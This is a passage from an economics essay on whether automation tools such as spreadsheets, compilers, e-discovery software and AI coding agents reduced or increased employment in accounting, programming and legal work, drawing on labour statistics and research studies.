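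It is also hard to say how much of this the spreadsheet caused. Autor and Thompson list an accounting clerk's routine tasks as recording transactions, reconciling bank statements, finding discrepancies, and compiling tables and graphs. Spreadsheets are good at compiling tables and graphs, but bookkeeping packages and bank databases probably took over most of the other tasks. The accountants Levy described used spreadsheets mainly to speed up their own analysis. The spreadsheet may therefore have contributed more to the new questions than to the loss of clerks. Accountants also had other sources of work, such as tax and reporting rules, that would have grown without it.

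People can point to real occupations to argue either that spreadsheets destroyed jobs or that they created them. But the workers who lost jobs were not necessarily the ones who got the new jobs. A bookkeeper who lost a job in 1985 gained nothing from an accounting vacancy if they weren't qualified to fill it.

### Which workers gained

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) explains why the same kind of automation can raise pay in one occupation and cut it in another. It compares accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks. Both groups did a lot of routine work that computers took over.

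| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Change in workers | Change in real hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% | +39% ($13.07 to $18.17) |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% | −13% ($14.30 to $12.43) |

In their explanation, a job is a bundle of tasks, and a worker must be able to do all the ones that machines don't. When computers took over basic bookkeeping, accounting clerks were left with problems that needed training and judgement. Fewer people could do the job, and those who could earned more. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that had required some skill, such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications. They were left mostly with counting, stocking and weighing, which many more people could do, so employment grew and pay fell.

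Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They compared official descriptions of each job's tasks from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They measured expertise by vocabulary, assuming that a description full of rare, field-specific words indicates specialised work. Occupations that lost their less expert tasks tended to have rising wages and falling employment, while those that lost their expert tasks tended to have falling wages and rising employment. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with occupations that gained tasks growing and those that lost tasks shrinking.

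That second result may help explain what happened to accountants. Spreadsheets took over the dullest part of their work, which on its own should have made the occupation smaller and better paid. But accountants also took on a new task, answering "what if" questions, and the number of accountants rose.

Another possible explanation for the decline in clerks is that companies had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this, but they assume that demand for an occupation's output has an elasticity above 1, so their model can't produce the satiation that Bessen found in cotton and steel. The rise in clerks' pay fits the expertise account better, since falling demand alone would tend to push wages down. However, average pay could have risen without any clerk getting a raise if the lowest-paid clerks left.

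The effect on programmers depends on whether writing code was the expert or the routine part of the job. If it was the expert part, automating it could bring in many new people at lower pay, as happened with inventory clerks.

### Programs by people who weren't programmers

A spreadsheet with formulas is a small program, and VisiCalc let people write one without training in programming. Before that, large companies usually left computing to a data-processing department. Levy tells how the chief financial officer of Connecticut Mutual, an insurer, couldn't get the information he wanted from his experts. He took an Apple computer and a copy of VisiCalc home for a weekend and produced it himself. On Monday he showed the experts, who came the following week to learn VisiCalc.

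This got him his answer quickly, but no professional programmer had looked at it. A printed spreadsheet shows results but not the formulas behind them. Kapor, whose company sold the leading product, said that a reader of the final results has "no way of knowing what the rules are, unless somebody tells you". In August 1984 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Texas oil and gas company had fired several executives after losing millions of dollars on an acquisition, a loss it traced to errors in a spreadsheet model.

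Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has spent decades collecting evidence on how common spreadsheet errors are. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) cites a survey in which 256 people each described one of their spreadsheets. For 42 percent of the spreadsheets, the most senior user was a chief executive. Other surveys found that few people tested their spreadsheets and that company controls were mostly informal.

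In the laboratory studies, researchers gave people a word problem with a known solution and counted the mistakes in their spreadsheets. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combines 14 such studies with 967 participants, who worked alone and got 3.9 percent of cells wrong on average. Professional programmers weren't much better, with errors in 1.9 to 3.7 percent of lines across four large collections of industrial code inspections.

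Small error rates add up because cells depend on each other. If each cell has a probability e of being wrong and a result depends on n cells, the probability of at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)^n. With e at 3.9 percent, this is 63 percent for 25 cells and 98 percent for 100. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which makes it too pessimistic for a sheet full of copied formulas. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) describes an audit of 50 working spreadsheets in which a single mistake affected about ten cells on average. The value of n should therefore be closer to the number of separately written formulas.

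Inspections of spreadsheets in actual use also found errors in most of them. In Panko's 2016 tally, inspectors found errors in 94 percent of 85 spreadsheets, usually after spending several days on each. Most of these inspectors were commercial auditors, whose clients presumably paid to have their larger and more important models examined, so the figure can't be applied to spreadsheets in general. The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Panko's earlier tally of 367 spreadsheets found errors in only 24 percent, but 273 of the spreadsheets came from one 1992 British study that reported only errors large enough to require extra tax. The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand counted a spreadsheet as wrong only if it was off by at least 5 percent, and 91 percent of its 23 spreadsheets still were. It seems safe to say that most large business models contained a significant mistake, but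 these inspections are much weaker evidence about small spreadsheets such as household budgets.

The best-known spreadsheet failure happened at the bank JP Morgan, which lost $6 billion on trades in 2012, partly because of a faulty formula for measuring risk. According to the BBC, the spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the risks looked half as large as they were. Someone who checked only the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong.

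Jackson's employee checked every figure by hand to catch arithmetic slips. Spreadsheets removed most of those slips but left mistakes of reasoning. In one experiment by Panko and a colleague, 45 percent of errors were faulty logic and 31 percent were omissions, meaning the person left out something the model needed. Reviewers are bad at finding both kinds. Across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people who inspected spreadsheets found 60 percent of the errors on average. In one of these studies, experienced developers looked for 14 errors. Each of the seven harder errors was found by fewer than 40 percent of them, and nobody found all 14.

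Software companies had long dealt with similar error rates by testing. Panko's 2000 paper reports that testing took about a third of their development effort and left errors in 0.1 to 0.3 percent of lines. Working in groups can also reduce errors in spreadsheets. In one small experiment, 86 percent of the 35 students working alone produced a spreadsheet with an error, compared with 27 percent of 15 groups of three. Three people's time costs three times as much, but that is still small compared with a saving like Jackson's.

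Most companies didn't pay for that extra time, perhaps partly because the people who built the spreadsheets trusted their own work. In another of Panko's experiments, students gave a median estimate of 10 percent for the chance that they had made a mistake, but 86 percent had made one. Someone who believes the risk is 10 percent has little reason to ask two colleagues to spend an afternoon looking for errors.

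## What did compilers do to the demand for programmers?

Programmers automated much of their own work twenty years before accountants got the electronic spreadsheet. A computer carries out only very simple instructions, such as copying a number from memory or adding two numbers, and in the early 1950s almost all programmers wrote these instructions one at a time. With a high-level language, which looks more like algebra or English, the programmer describes a calculation and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for a particular machine.

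In April 1957 IBM released a compiler for FORTRAN, short for "formula translating system", to run on its 704, a large scientific computer. In FORTRAN, a calculation of someone's weekly pay takes one line:

`PAY = HOURS * RATE + BONUS`

Without the compiler, a 704 programmer would have written four instructions.

| Instruction | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| LDQ HOURS | Copies the hours from memory into a register, a small store for numbers in use |
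| FMP RATE | Multiplies them by the hourly rate |
| FAD BONUS | Adds the bonus |
| STO PAY | Saves the result in memory |

Backus (1958) reports in *Automatic Programming* that one FORTRAN statement replaced seven machine instructions on average. The compiler saved more labour on calculations that ran through long tables of data, because a person coding by hand had to work out where in memory each number was.

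### What FORTRAN saved

John Backus, who led the FORTRAN team, described its motives in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (Backus, 1981). In 1954 a computer centre usually spent at least as much on programmers as on the computer, and debugging took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time. Programming and debugging could therefore account for three quarters of a centre's costs. Backus saw that this share would grow as computers got cheaper.

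Most programmers doubted that a compiler could write good code. Earlier systems for making programming easier had slowed computers down by a factor of five or ten. Backus's team feared that people would reject FORTRAN if its programs ran at half the speed of hand-written ones, so the team put most of its effort into making them fast. It expected to finish the compiler in six months but took more than two years.

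In one early test, a programmer wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours, and the compiler turned them into about 1,000 instructions. The programmer thought that coding the job by hand might have taken three days. Backus, Beeber and colleagues chose this example for *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (1957) and admitted that a single case seldom proves much. The Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract and kept careful records, provided better evidence. Backus reported in 1958 that its cost per working instruction was about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as without it.

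George Ryckman, who supervised computer operations at General Motors Research Laboratories at the time, recalled in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* that FORTRAN cut the effort of programming and coding by a factor of 5 to 10, not counting the time people spent formulating the problem. Once he included computer time, the total cost of a typical assignment fell by a factor of 2.5. Brooks (1986) wrote in *No Silver Bullet* that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity.

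Ryckman also reported that GM used the savings to write larger and more complex programs, and that engineers outside the programming group learned to write their own. He estimated that the laboratories' computing workload grew at least three times as fast as it would have if their own programmers had kept coding by hand.

We can assume for simplicity that GM wrote three times as many programs as it otherwise would have. If each program cost 2.5 times less, GM would have spent 20 percent more in total, but coding would have taken 40 to 70 percent fewer hours. Faster growth over several years could have made up for the lost hours. But Ryckman based his estimate on measurements of programmers' productivity, so it may reflect how much more they could produce rather than how much more GM wanted.

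### How many programmers were there?

Nobody has a good count of programmers for the 1950s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics began tracking them only in 1972, according to the historian Nathan Ensmenger's blog post *How many programmers are there?*. He writes in *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over* that there were none in 1945, and that by 1967 industry observers put the number in the United States at 100,000 or more.

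Government economists estimated that there were about 176,000 programmers in 1970. Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues (1974) also found in *Computer Manpower Outlook* that jobs in all computer occupations more than quadrupled during the 1960s, to 765,000. Total employment in science and technology grew by only 81 percent over the decade, from 1.05 million to 1.89 million, according to Science and Engineering Indicators' *Science and technology employment, by occupation* (2006). But 300,000 of the 765,000 computer workers were keypunch operators, who typed data onto punched cards.

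Another estimate, in *Enumerating full-time programmers*, is 180,000 for 1973, considerably fewer than earlier reports had suggested. The paper therefore asked whether colleges were training too many programmers. Together, the figures suggest very fast growth in the 1960s and a slowdown in the early 1970s, but the slowdown may be partly an illusion because the sources counted programmers in different ways. In 1993, the National Academies' *Computing Professionals* still reported missing, poor and conflicting data.

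Compilers took over the part of the job that programmers considered an art, and Autor and Thompson's account of expertise would lead us to expect more programmers at lower pay. The number did rise, but The Computer Boys recounts a 1967 Fortune report that competition for programmers had made programming probably the highest-paid technological occupation in the country. Demand was evidently growing faster than employers could find experienced people, even though FORTRAN had made programming much easier to learn.

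### Compilers or cheaper computers?

Computers became cheaper and far more numerous during the same years. About 66 IBM 704s were in use at FORTRAN sites in late 1958. By the early 1970s, Critchlow and colleagues counted more than 100,000 computers of all kinds in the United States, and Ensmenger puts the number at more than 165,000.

Jevons multiplied the number of works by the coal each one burned, and we can similarly multiply the number of computers by the programmers per computer. GM Research had 15 to 20 full-time programmers when it used a single 704. In 1970 the country had fewer than two programmers per computer. Many of the later machines were small, so this comparison exaggerates the decline, but the occupation clearly grew because there were more computers, not because each one had more programmers.

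Compilers still mattered, because the savings from compilers and from cheaper computers reinforced each other. Suppose a computer centre with Backus's cost structure spends $50 on programmers and $50 on its computer, with half of the computer spending going to debugging. A compiler then cuts the cost of programming and debugging to a quarter, and computers later become ten times cheaper.

| Case | Programmers | Computer | Total |
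|---|---|---|---|
| Coding by hand | $50.00 | $50.00 | $100.00 |
| Compiler only | $12.50 | $31.25 | $43.75 |
| Cheaper computer only | $50.00 | $5.00 | $55.00 |
| Both | $12.50 | $3.13 | $15.63 |

The compiler alone cuts the cost of the same work by a factor of 2.3, close to what Ryckman measured. The cheaper computer alone cuts it by a factor of 1.8. Together they cut it by a factor of 6.4, more than the two factors multiplied, because each change removes a cost that would have limited the savings from the other. Compilers made cheap computers worth buying, and those computers let people run more programs. We therefore can't split the growth in programming jobs between compilers and hardware.

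In the last row, programmers account for 80 percent of the remaining cost, which gave computer makers a strong reason to keep reducing the need for them. In 1974, Critchlow and colleagues expected easier languages and ready-made programs to moderate demand for programmers. They projected 250,000 programmers by 1980, an increase of about 40 percent. They projected a 60 percent increase in systems analysts, who worked out what a computer system should do.

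### The software crisis of 1968

In October 1968 NATO's science committee held a conference on software engineering in Garmisch, Germany. *Dijkstra's Crisis* (Haigh, 2010) summarises the usual account, in which people who had never met were shocked to find that they had the same troubles, and agreed that a "software crisis" was under way. In the proceedings, *Software Engineering* (edited by Naur and Randell, 1969), J. W. Graham complains that developers built software the way the Wright brothers built aeroplanes: "build the whole thing, push it off the cliff, let it crash".

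Some historians are sceptical. Hellige (2006) argues that the organisers greatly exaggerated the crisis while offering remedies for it. But the complaints began before the conference and continued long after it. Ensmenger and Aspray cite a 1961 article on a "gap in programming support", a 1962 article on "software turmoil", and a 1994 article that called the crisis chronic. The difficulty was probably real, and "crisis" was probably the wrong word for something that lasted more than thirty years.

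Compilers probably contributed to the software crisis by making larger programs practical. At GM, testing a FORTRAN program of more than 300 or 400 statements was at first too expensive, because the compiler had to translate the whole program again after each correction. FORTRAN II, which IBM released in 1958, largely removed this limit by letting programmers compile the pieces separately, but it did not help them foresee how the pieces would work together. The crisis is evidence that people were attempting programs they could not build reliably. It does not show that compilers alone were responsible, because faster computers with more memory also encouraged larger programs.

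The extra programs also needed maintenance. The Computer Boys' *The Tip of the AI Iceberg* quotes a 1982 list of management myths, including that maintenance "is the place to dump your trainees". Packaged software, which one company writes and sells to many customers, later became very successful. According to *Fifty Years of Software Engineering*, some large systems built for a single customer still have problems like those of 1968.

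### Programmers and developers

American statistics now divide people who write software into several occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* (2026) series shows 689,000 full-time "computer programmers" in 2000 and 485,000 in 2007, a fall of 30 percent. Taken alone, this series would suggest that the occupation was collapsing.

Official figures for 2010, reproduced by the blogger Sieling, list 363,100 computer programmers and 520,800 developers of applications alone. The wider group that includes both grew from 1.40 million to 1.67 million over seven yearly surveys in the 2010s, according to Hashrocket's *Extracting programmer employment data from BLS*. Ensmenger thinks some of the missing programmers moved into other categories when the Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its definitions.

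In the official descriptions, a programmer mainly turns someone else's design into code, while a developer also works on the design. The data are therefore consistent with the shift from coding towards design that the 1974 projections anticipated, but as with bookkeepers and accountants, some of the shift may be only a change of title. Titles had changed before. At the 1978 conference where Ryckman spoke, an audience member asked when "programmer" had replaced "coder". Changes of title could also distort employment figures since 2022.

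### Is a coding agent like a compiler?

A FORTRAN statement has an exact meaning. The programmer who wrote the 47 statements got wrong results at first, then found and corrected the mistake in one statement without studying the 1,000 instructions the compiler had produced. This worked because the compiler did not introduce new errors into each program.

The compiler took some time to become that reliable. Ryckman remembered many translation errors, and for months in 1957 the FORTRAN team received reports of them by telegram, mail and telephone. The team traced each error and sent every site cards with the correction. Because each correction helped all users, the effort of checking the compiler became very small per program translated.

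A request to a coding agent is usually much less exact than the source code given to a compiler. If a hotel asks for a way for guests to cancel bookings, the agent has to choose how late they may cancel and whether they get a refund, and it may choose differently next time. Suppose testing a compiler costs $1 million. That is $100 per program if it translates 10,000 programs, and $10 if it translates 100,000. If a person needs two hours at $100 an hour to check an agent's program, the cost is $200 per program however many there are. Better models improve results for everyone, and compilers and automated tests catch some of an agent's errors, but someone still has to notice that the refund rule isn't the one the hotel wanted.

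Compilers also left design to people. Brooks divided the work of building software into essential tasks, such as working out what the program must do and how its parts fit together, and accidental tasks, which express the result in a form a machine can run. In *No Silver Bullet* he considered specification, design and testing the hard part. If a share a of the effort is accidental, removing all of it multiplies productivity by 1 / (1 − a). A fivefold gain from high-level languages would mean that at least 80 percent of the earlier effort had been accidental. A further tenfold gain would require 90 percent of the remaining effort to be accidental, and Brooks didn't believe it was.

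His limit doesn't apply to a tool that also does essential work. Coding agents already do some of it, since they make the design decisions that a request leaves open. If they take over most of it, the history of compilers gives little reason to expect that demand for programmers will last.

Compilers also arrived when people had found few uses for computers, so demand was far from satiated. Backus's 1958 paper mentions FORTRAN programs to play chess, print weather maps and prove theorems in geometry. The geometry program was to have about 16,000 machine instructions, and some of the people working on such programs thought they would be virtually impossible to write by hand. Some firms today have uses for software that are just as far out of reach, including Levie's ten-person company without an app. But in the 1960s the owner of each new computer needed programs for it, whereas most offices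 that adopt coding agents already have a lot of software.

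## What has cheaper document review done to legal work?

The software used for document review in lawsuits is a closer precedent for today's AI than the spreadsheet or the compiler. It learns a lawyer's judgement from examples, and people still have to check some of its answers because they are only probably right.

Before an American lawsuit goes to trial, each side can require the other to hand over documents relevant to the case. Lawyers call this stage discovery, or e-discovery when the records are electronic. The side that receives a request has to collect its files, remove duplicates and decide which documents are responsive, meaning they fall within the request. It also has to find and hold back privileged documents, such as confidential letters to its own lawyers.

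Shannon Capone Kirk, who ran e-discovery at the law firm Ropes & Gray, described the old method in WGBH's *From Post-it Notes to Algorithms* (2017). As a new lawyer in the late 1990s, Kirk spent weeks at a time in warehouses and conference rooms, reading paper from boxes and marking the relevant pages with Post-it notes. Firms would put 50 to 75 junior lawyers on a single review.

*Where the Money Goes* (2012), a RAND report by Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras, breaks down the cost of producing documents in 57 cases from eight very large companies. Review typically accounted for 73 percent of the cost, processing for 19 percent and collection for 8 percent. About 70 percent of the spending went to outside law firms. The companies volunteered and picked their own cases, so the percentages may not hold for other litigants.

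Review was expensive because people can only read so fast. The fastest review speeds that RAND found anyone claiming were about 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. Even at that rate, a million documents take 10,000 hours, and a firm charging $200 an hour would bill $2 million. Contract lawyers, whom firms hire by the project, were much cheaper. Kellie Tiller, who did this work after law school, earned less than $30 an hour, according to WGBH. RAND thought pay for such work probably would not fall further.

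Lawyers' document review was also unreliable. In one study that RAND describes, seven teams of lawyers with the same training and instructions judged the same 28,000 documents, sorted into 12,000 groups. One team found 23 percent of the groups responsive and another found 54 percent.

### How the software learns

Lawyers began to automate review in the 1990s with keyword searches. Remus and Levy (2017), in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, explain why these worked badly. A search for "automobile" misses a memo about a "vehicle", and a search for "chip" returns both computer chips and chocolate chips. (Frank Levy, an economist at MIT, is not the Levy who wrote about spreadsheets.)

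Newer software, known as technology-assisted review or predictive coding, works from examples. A lawyer who knows the case reads a sample of perhaps one or two thousand documents and codes each as responsive or not. The software describes every document with numbers, such as how often certain words, phrases or clusters of related words appear. It estimates a weight for each number so that the weighted sum matches the lawyer's answers as closely as possible, then uses these weights to give every unread document a probability of being responsive. Lawyers check a new sample and the software adjusts its weights, and they repeat this until its predictions mostly match the lawyers' coding.

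In a later version, called continuous active learning, lawyers read the highest-ranked documents first and the software learns from each new decision. They stop when the highest-ranked unread documents are no longer responsive.

Recall is the share of responsive documents that the software finds, and precision is the share of the documents it flags that are responsive. Suppose 50,000 of a million documents are responsive, and the software has a recall of 80 percent and a precision of 50 percent. It flags 80,000 documents, of which 40,000 are responsive. Lawyers read those 80,000 and a training sample of 2,000. At 100 documents an hour, this takes 820 hours, compared with 10,000 hours to read all the documents. The lawyers miss the other 10,000 responsive documents. If they lower the probability threshold for flagging a document, they will miss fewer but read more.

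Bessen's Atlantic article *The Automation Paradox* (2016) cites a study in which software found 95 percent of the relevant documents and human reviewers found 51 percent. RAND cites an estimate from Equivio, which sold predictive coding software, that predictive coding would have saved about 80 percent of lawyers' hours on one review. The estimate did not include the cost of the software. RAND found few studies of accuracy, but most suggested that the software did at least as well as people.

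### Two cases 33 years apart

In March 2011, John Markoff of the New York Times gave the best-known illustration of the savings. Language Log's *Legal automation* (2011) quotes his account of a 1978 antitrust case in which five television studios spent more than $2.2 million examining six million documents. Markoff reported that in January 2011 the firm Blackstone Discovery helped analyse 1.5 million documents for less than $100,000.

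The cost per document fell from about 37 cents to less than 7 cents, a factor of 5.5. Consumer prices rose about 3.4-fold between the two cases, so the fall after inflation was almost nineteenfold. But a reporter chose these cases for their striking contrast, and the 2011 price may not include everything that lawyers did with the documents afterwards. The 2011 case was also far from typical. None of the eight companies RAND studied was using predictive coding for review, and at the end of 2011 RAND could not find any publicised case in which anyone had.

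If the cost of review fell by three quarters, the target RAND set, the total cost of producing documents would fall by 55 percent. Companies would have to produce 2.2 times as many documents to spend as much as before. If review hours per document fell by 80 percent, companies would have to produce five times as many documents to keep the same number of reviewers busy.

### More paralegals, but why?

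E-discovery software took over work done by paralegals, who assist lawyers by organising files, doing research and drafting documents. Bessen nevertheless found in census data that the number of paralegals and legal-support workers had grown by over 50,000 since 2000, faster than the labour force as a whole. The number of lawyers grew by a quarter of a million. Over the same period, e-discovery software became a billion-dollar business.

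These figures rule out the claim that the software emptied law offices, but they don't show whether it created the new jobs. Email and electronic files had multiplied the records a company might have to search. In IAALS's *Electronic Discovery*, a 2007 report from a legal research institute, a federal magistrate judge asked readers to imagine having to review every email, voicemail, spreadsheet and database they had ever created, sent or received. Federal courts changed their rules on electronic records in 2006 and several times in the next few years, and most states changed theirs too. The economy also grew. LPE Project's *Techno-Utopian, Cyclical, Political* contrasts explanations of legal employment based on technology with those based on the business cycle, in which more lawyers are mainly a sign of more economic activity.

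Suppose email multiplies the documents in a typical case by ten, and software lets each paralegal handle five times as many. The work doubles because of the email, not the software. Without the software, paralegals would have had ten times as much work, or more likely the parties would have settled and judges would have limited document requests. Whether the software increased or reduced the number of paralegal jobs depends on which would have happened.

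Most of the growth that Bessen reports must have come before 2012, when a federal judge first approved predictive coding. It therefore coincided mainly with keyword searches and on-screen review, and is weak evidence about the effects of machine-learning software.

The number of paralegals is uncertain. For 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* gives 376,200, while Data USA's *Paralegals & legal assistants* gives about 472,000. The gap of about 96,000 is almost twice the growth that Bessen found.

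The growth has probably stopped. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected only 600 more paralegal jobs from 2024 to 2034. Legal secretaries, whom official statistics class as office staff, would fall from 156,300 to 147,300, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. The Bureau's newest *Employment Projections* (2026) show all legal occupations growing by 2.9 percent from 2025 to 2035, compared with 3.5 percent for all jobs. Median pay for paralegals still rose about 3 percent in the year to May 2025, to $62,890.

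### How much of a lawyer's time was exposed?

Remus and Levy tested the idea that software was displacing large numbers of lawyers. They used invoices that law firms sent to corporate clients between 2012 and early 2015, which listed lawyers' hours by task. The 2014 invoices totaled $2.31 billion. They rated how much the software of the time would reduce the need for lawyers in each task.

| Task | Share of billed hours, firms with over 1,000 lawyers | Effect on employment, as rated in 2017 |
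|---|---|---|
| Document review in litigation | 4.1% | Strong |
| Due diligence before a deal | 2.0% | Moderate |
| Drafting contracts, wills and similar documents | 5.0% | Moderate |
| Legal research | 0.5% | Moderate |
| Legal writing, such as briefs | 11.4% | Weak |

Software that did all the document review would have removed only about 4 percent of the hours these firms billed, partly because firms had already sent much of that work to contract lawyers before the 2008 financial crisis. The data exclude contract lawyers and lawyers who practise alone, who make up about 40 percent of the profession. The billing categories are also imprecise. One interviewee told Remus and Levy that clients dislike paying for research, so partners may bill it as something else.

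In 2017 WGBH reported Levy's estimate that technology was replacing about 2 percent of lawyers' work each year, a rate that would remove about 18 percent of a lawyer's current work in ten years. Growing demand could easily have offset that loss, but Levy said demand had been flat for seven or eight years. Remus and Levy cite official figures in which the inflation-adjusted value of legal services shrank by 0.6 percent a year from 2007 to 2013, while the number of lawyers grew by 1.9 percent a year. The decline in legal services is the opposite of what the Jevons argument predicts, though the recession explains at least some of it.

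The low rating for legal writing is out of date. Remus and Levy thought computers could not handle precedent, because a lawyer can use the same case to support opposite positions. Language models now draft briefs and memos, so more of the job is exposed to automation. The five tasks in the table take up 23 percent of billed hours. If AI halved that time, demand for legal work would have to grow by 13 percent to keep the same lawyers busy.

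### When the other side also gets the software

Litigation is partly a contest, and economists often describe contests with a model by Gordon Tullock. Two sides fight over a prize worth V. If one does x units of work and the other does y, the first side's chance of winning is x / (x + y). Each side adds work until one more unit costs as much as it adds to expected winnings. If a unit costs c for both sides, each side does V / (4c) units and spends V / 4.

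In this model, each side's spending does not depend on the cost of a unit of legal work. In a dispute over $1 million where a unit costs $1,000, each side buys 250 units for $250,000. If AI cuts the cost to $200, each buys 1,250 units, still for $250,000. Each does five times as much work but still wins half the time. If all the cost is labour, hours also stay the same, so the elasticity of demand is exactly 1. If part of the $200 pays for computing, hours fall.

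The result is different if only one side has the AI. That side buys about 694 units and wins five times out of six, while its opponent cuts back from 250 units to 139. Both spend less, about $139,000 each. When the weaker side gets the same tool, spending rises back to $250,000 each, and the side that was ahead has to do 80 percent more work than when it alone had the tool. Los Angeles Review of Books' *Automating the Professions* similarly suggests that software might create complex work for lawyers by empowering a new generation of plaintiffs' lawyers.

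Discovery links the two sides more directly, because each side reads the documents the other produces. Federal judges also weigh the burden of a request against its likely benefit, so cheaper review makes a broad request harder to refuse. The model leaves out both effects, and in practice cheaper review could increase total hours. But courts can also limit the race. Federal appeals courts used to cap briefs at 50 pages, but computers let lawyers fit much more text on a page. In 1998 the courts' rules committee called the old limit "virtually meaningless", and the courts began limiting the number of words instead.

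### Chang's Jevons argument for lawyers

Chang (2026) makes the fullest case that AI will increase legal work, in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, an essay for the New York University Law Review's online edition. Chang concludes, "When we become more efficient at something valuable, we do more of it." This is often true of output. Chang also predicts that lawyers will not spend less time practising law. This is harder to establish, and Chang offers four mechanisms.

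Lower costs could bring in clients who could not afford a lawyer before, but only if firms pass on the savings. Chang expects most firms to go on billing by the hour, and cites a Bloomberg Law report that 39 percent had predicted a shift to other kinds of fee but only 9 percent had seen one. Chang also expects lawyers who use AI to charge more per hour. If a lawyer does ten hours' work in one hour and charges ten times the hourly rate, the bill stays the same and the work is no more affordable for new clients.

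Chang's second mechanism is latent demand. Low-income Americans get no help or inadequate help with 92 percent of their civil legal problems, and legal aid organisations funded by the federal Legal Services Corporation turn away 49 percent of nearly two million requests a year. But need is not the same as economic demand, and Chang accepts that a poor family may be unable to pay even $25 an hour. Chang responds that if AI cut the labour per case by 80 percent, a legal aid clinic could represent five tenants for what one costs now. The tenants would benefit greatly, but the clinic's budget is fixed, so its lawyers would work the same hours as before. Legal work would grow only if funders gave more.

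The third mechanism is that standards rise. After the Lexis database made it quicker to search case law in 1973, lawyers researched more thoroughly instead of billing fewer hours, and courts and clients came to expect this. Word processors made documents longer. Rising standards seem to be the best supported of the four mechanisms, and rivalry between the parties would help explain them. Chang's e-discovery example is less convincing. Chang argues that efficient review did not reduce discovery costs, and cites RAND for the claim that litigation became no simpler or cheaper after 2006. But the companies RAND studied weren't using predictive coding for review, so their bills reflect what electronic records cost before efficient review arrived.

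Finally, AI creates new tasks, such as writing prompts and checking output for errors. This mechanism works against the first one, because every hour of checking adds to the price the client pays. To support the claim that AI creates tasks, Chang cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They found that new tasks made up for the labour that automation displaced in the American economy between 1947 and 1987. Over the following thirty years, automation displaced labour faster than new tasks restored it.

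Chang also relies on an example from Bessen's research, in which cash machines cut the number of tellers in a typical city bank branch from about 20 to 13 but banks opened 43 percent more branches. Multiplying these figures gives 7 percent fewer tellers in city branches. Chang does cite growth in total teller employment, but only from 1999 to 2009, before most people banked on their phones.

As evidence that AI isn't hurting lawyers, Chang notes that 93.4 percent of 2024 law graduates found work within ten months, the highest rate on record. Large American firms choose most of their new lawyers about two years before they start, so many of these graduates had offers before firms had much experience with AI. More recent evidence is mixed. In autumn 2026, Law360's *Legal Sector Adds 2K Jobs, For 6th Straight Month Of Growth* reported growth in American legal jobs. In June, The Global Recruiter's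 *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reported that paralegal vacancies had fallen by more than 60 percent since 2023 while the number of qualified solicitors kept growing. Vacancies fall faster than jobs when employers become cautious, whatever the cause. But the pattern resembles what happened to bookkeepers and accountants, where the more junior occupation shrank and the more senior one grew.

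### Filings by people without lawyers

Many people who need legal help may never have a lawyer. Chang reports that at least one party has no lawyer in more than two thirds of state court cases, and in nearly 80 percent of family cases. A tenant who once wrote to the court by hand, or did not answer at all, can now ask a chatbot for a motion in proper legal form. This adds to legal work without adding to lawyers' hours on the tenant's side. The landlord's lawyer may have to do more, as the stronger side does in Tullock's model when its opponent catches up.

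The results can contain errors that are hard to detect. A language model produces likely text, so it may write a plausible citation to a case that never existed. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a man suing an airline filed a brief with six invented decisions from ChatGPT, and in June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined them and their firm $5,000. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with such inventions. It had several hundred entries by the end of 2025, many of them concerning people without lawyers. The list includes only cases in which someone noticed the invention and a judge wrote about it, so it can't be used to estimate the share of filings that contain invented citations. Tools that look up each case in a legal database can prevent most outright inventions, but they help less when the case is real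 and the filing misdescribes it.

Suppose a tenant spends a few minutes on a motion that cites twelve cases. A court clerk who needs ten minutes to find and skim each case will spend two hours checking them. The landlord's lawyer has to do the same checking and bills the landlord for it. Courts generally don't charge by the page, so fees don't discourage long filings. Legislatures decide how many judges there are, and if filings grow faster than staff, cases wait longer or each gets less attention.

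Some of those filings will be good claims that people would otherwise have dropped. To separate that benefit from the burden, researchers would need to compare similar courts before and after chatbots spread, measuring how many cases people bring, how many pages they file, how long judges and clerks spend on each case, and how often people without lawyers win.

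## Has cheaper code produced more software that people use?

Unlike a court, which has to deal with every motion that a party files, people can ignore a new app. To learn whether AI has given people more useful software, researchers have to track whether code is released and whether anyone uses the result.

For *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code, and counted new software in four online stores. Mert Demirer, an economist at MIT, also worked on the study of AI model prices on OpenRouter.

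### After developers adopt AI

The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which GitHub launched in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, which spread from early 2025, edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take a task, work on it alone and submit a pull request.

Developers tend to try new tools when they are busy, so a simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the benefit. The team matched each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request at the same time one year earlier and had made a similar number of commits in the preceding weeks. It used the earlier year because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. In this design, which economists call a matched event study, the team measured how much each adopter's weekly output rose above their own earlier average,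 then subtracted the change for the matched developer. For autonomous agents, the team counted the agents' own output, which was zero before adoption.

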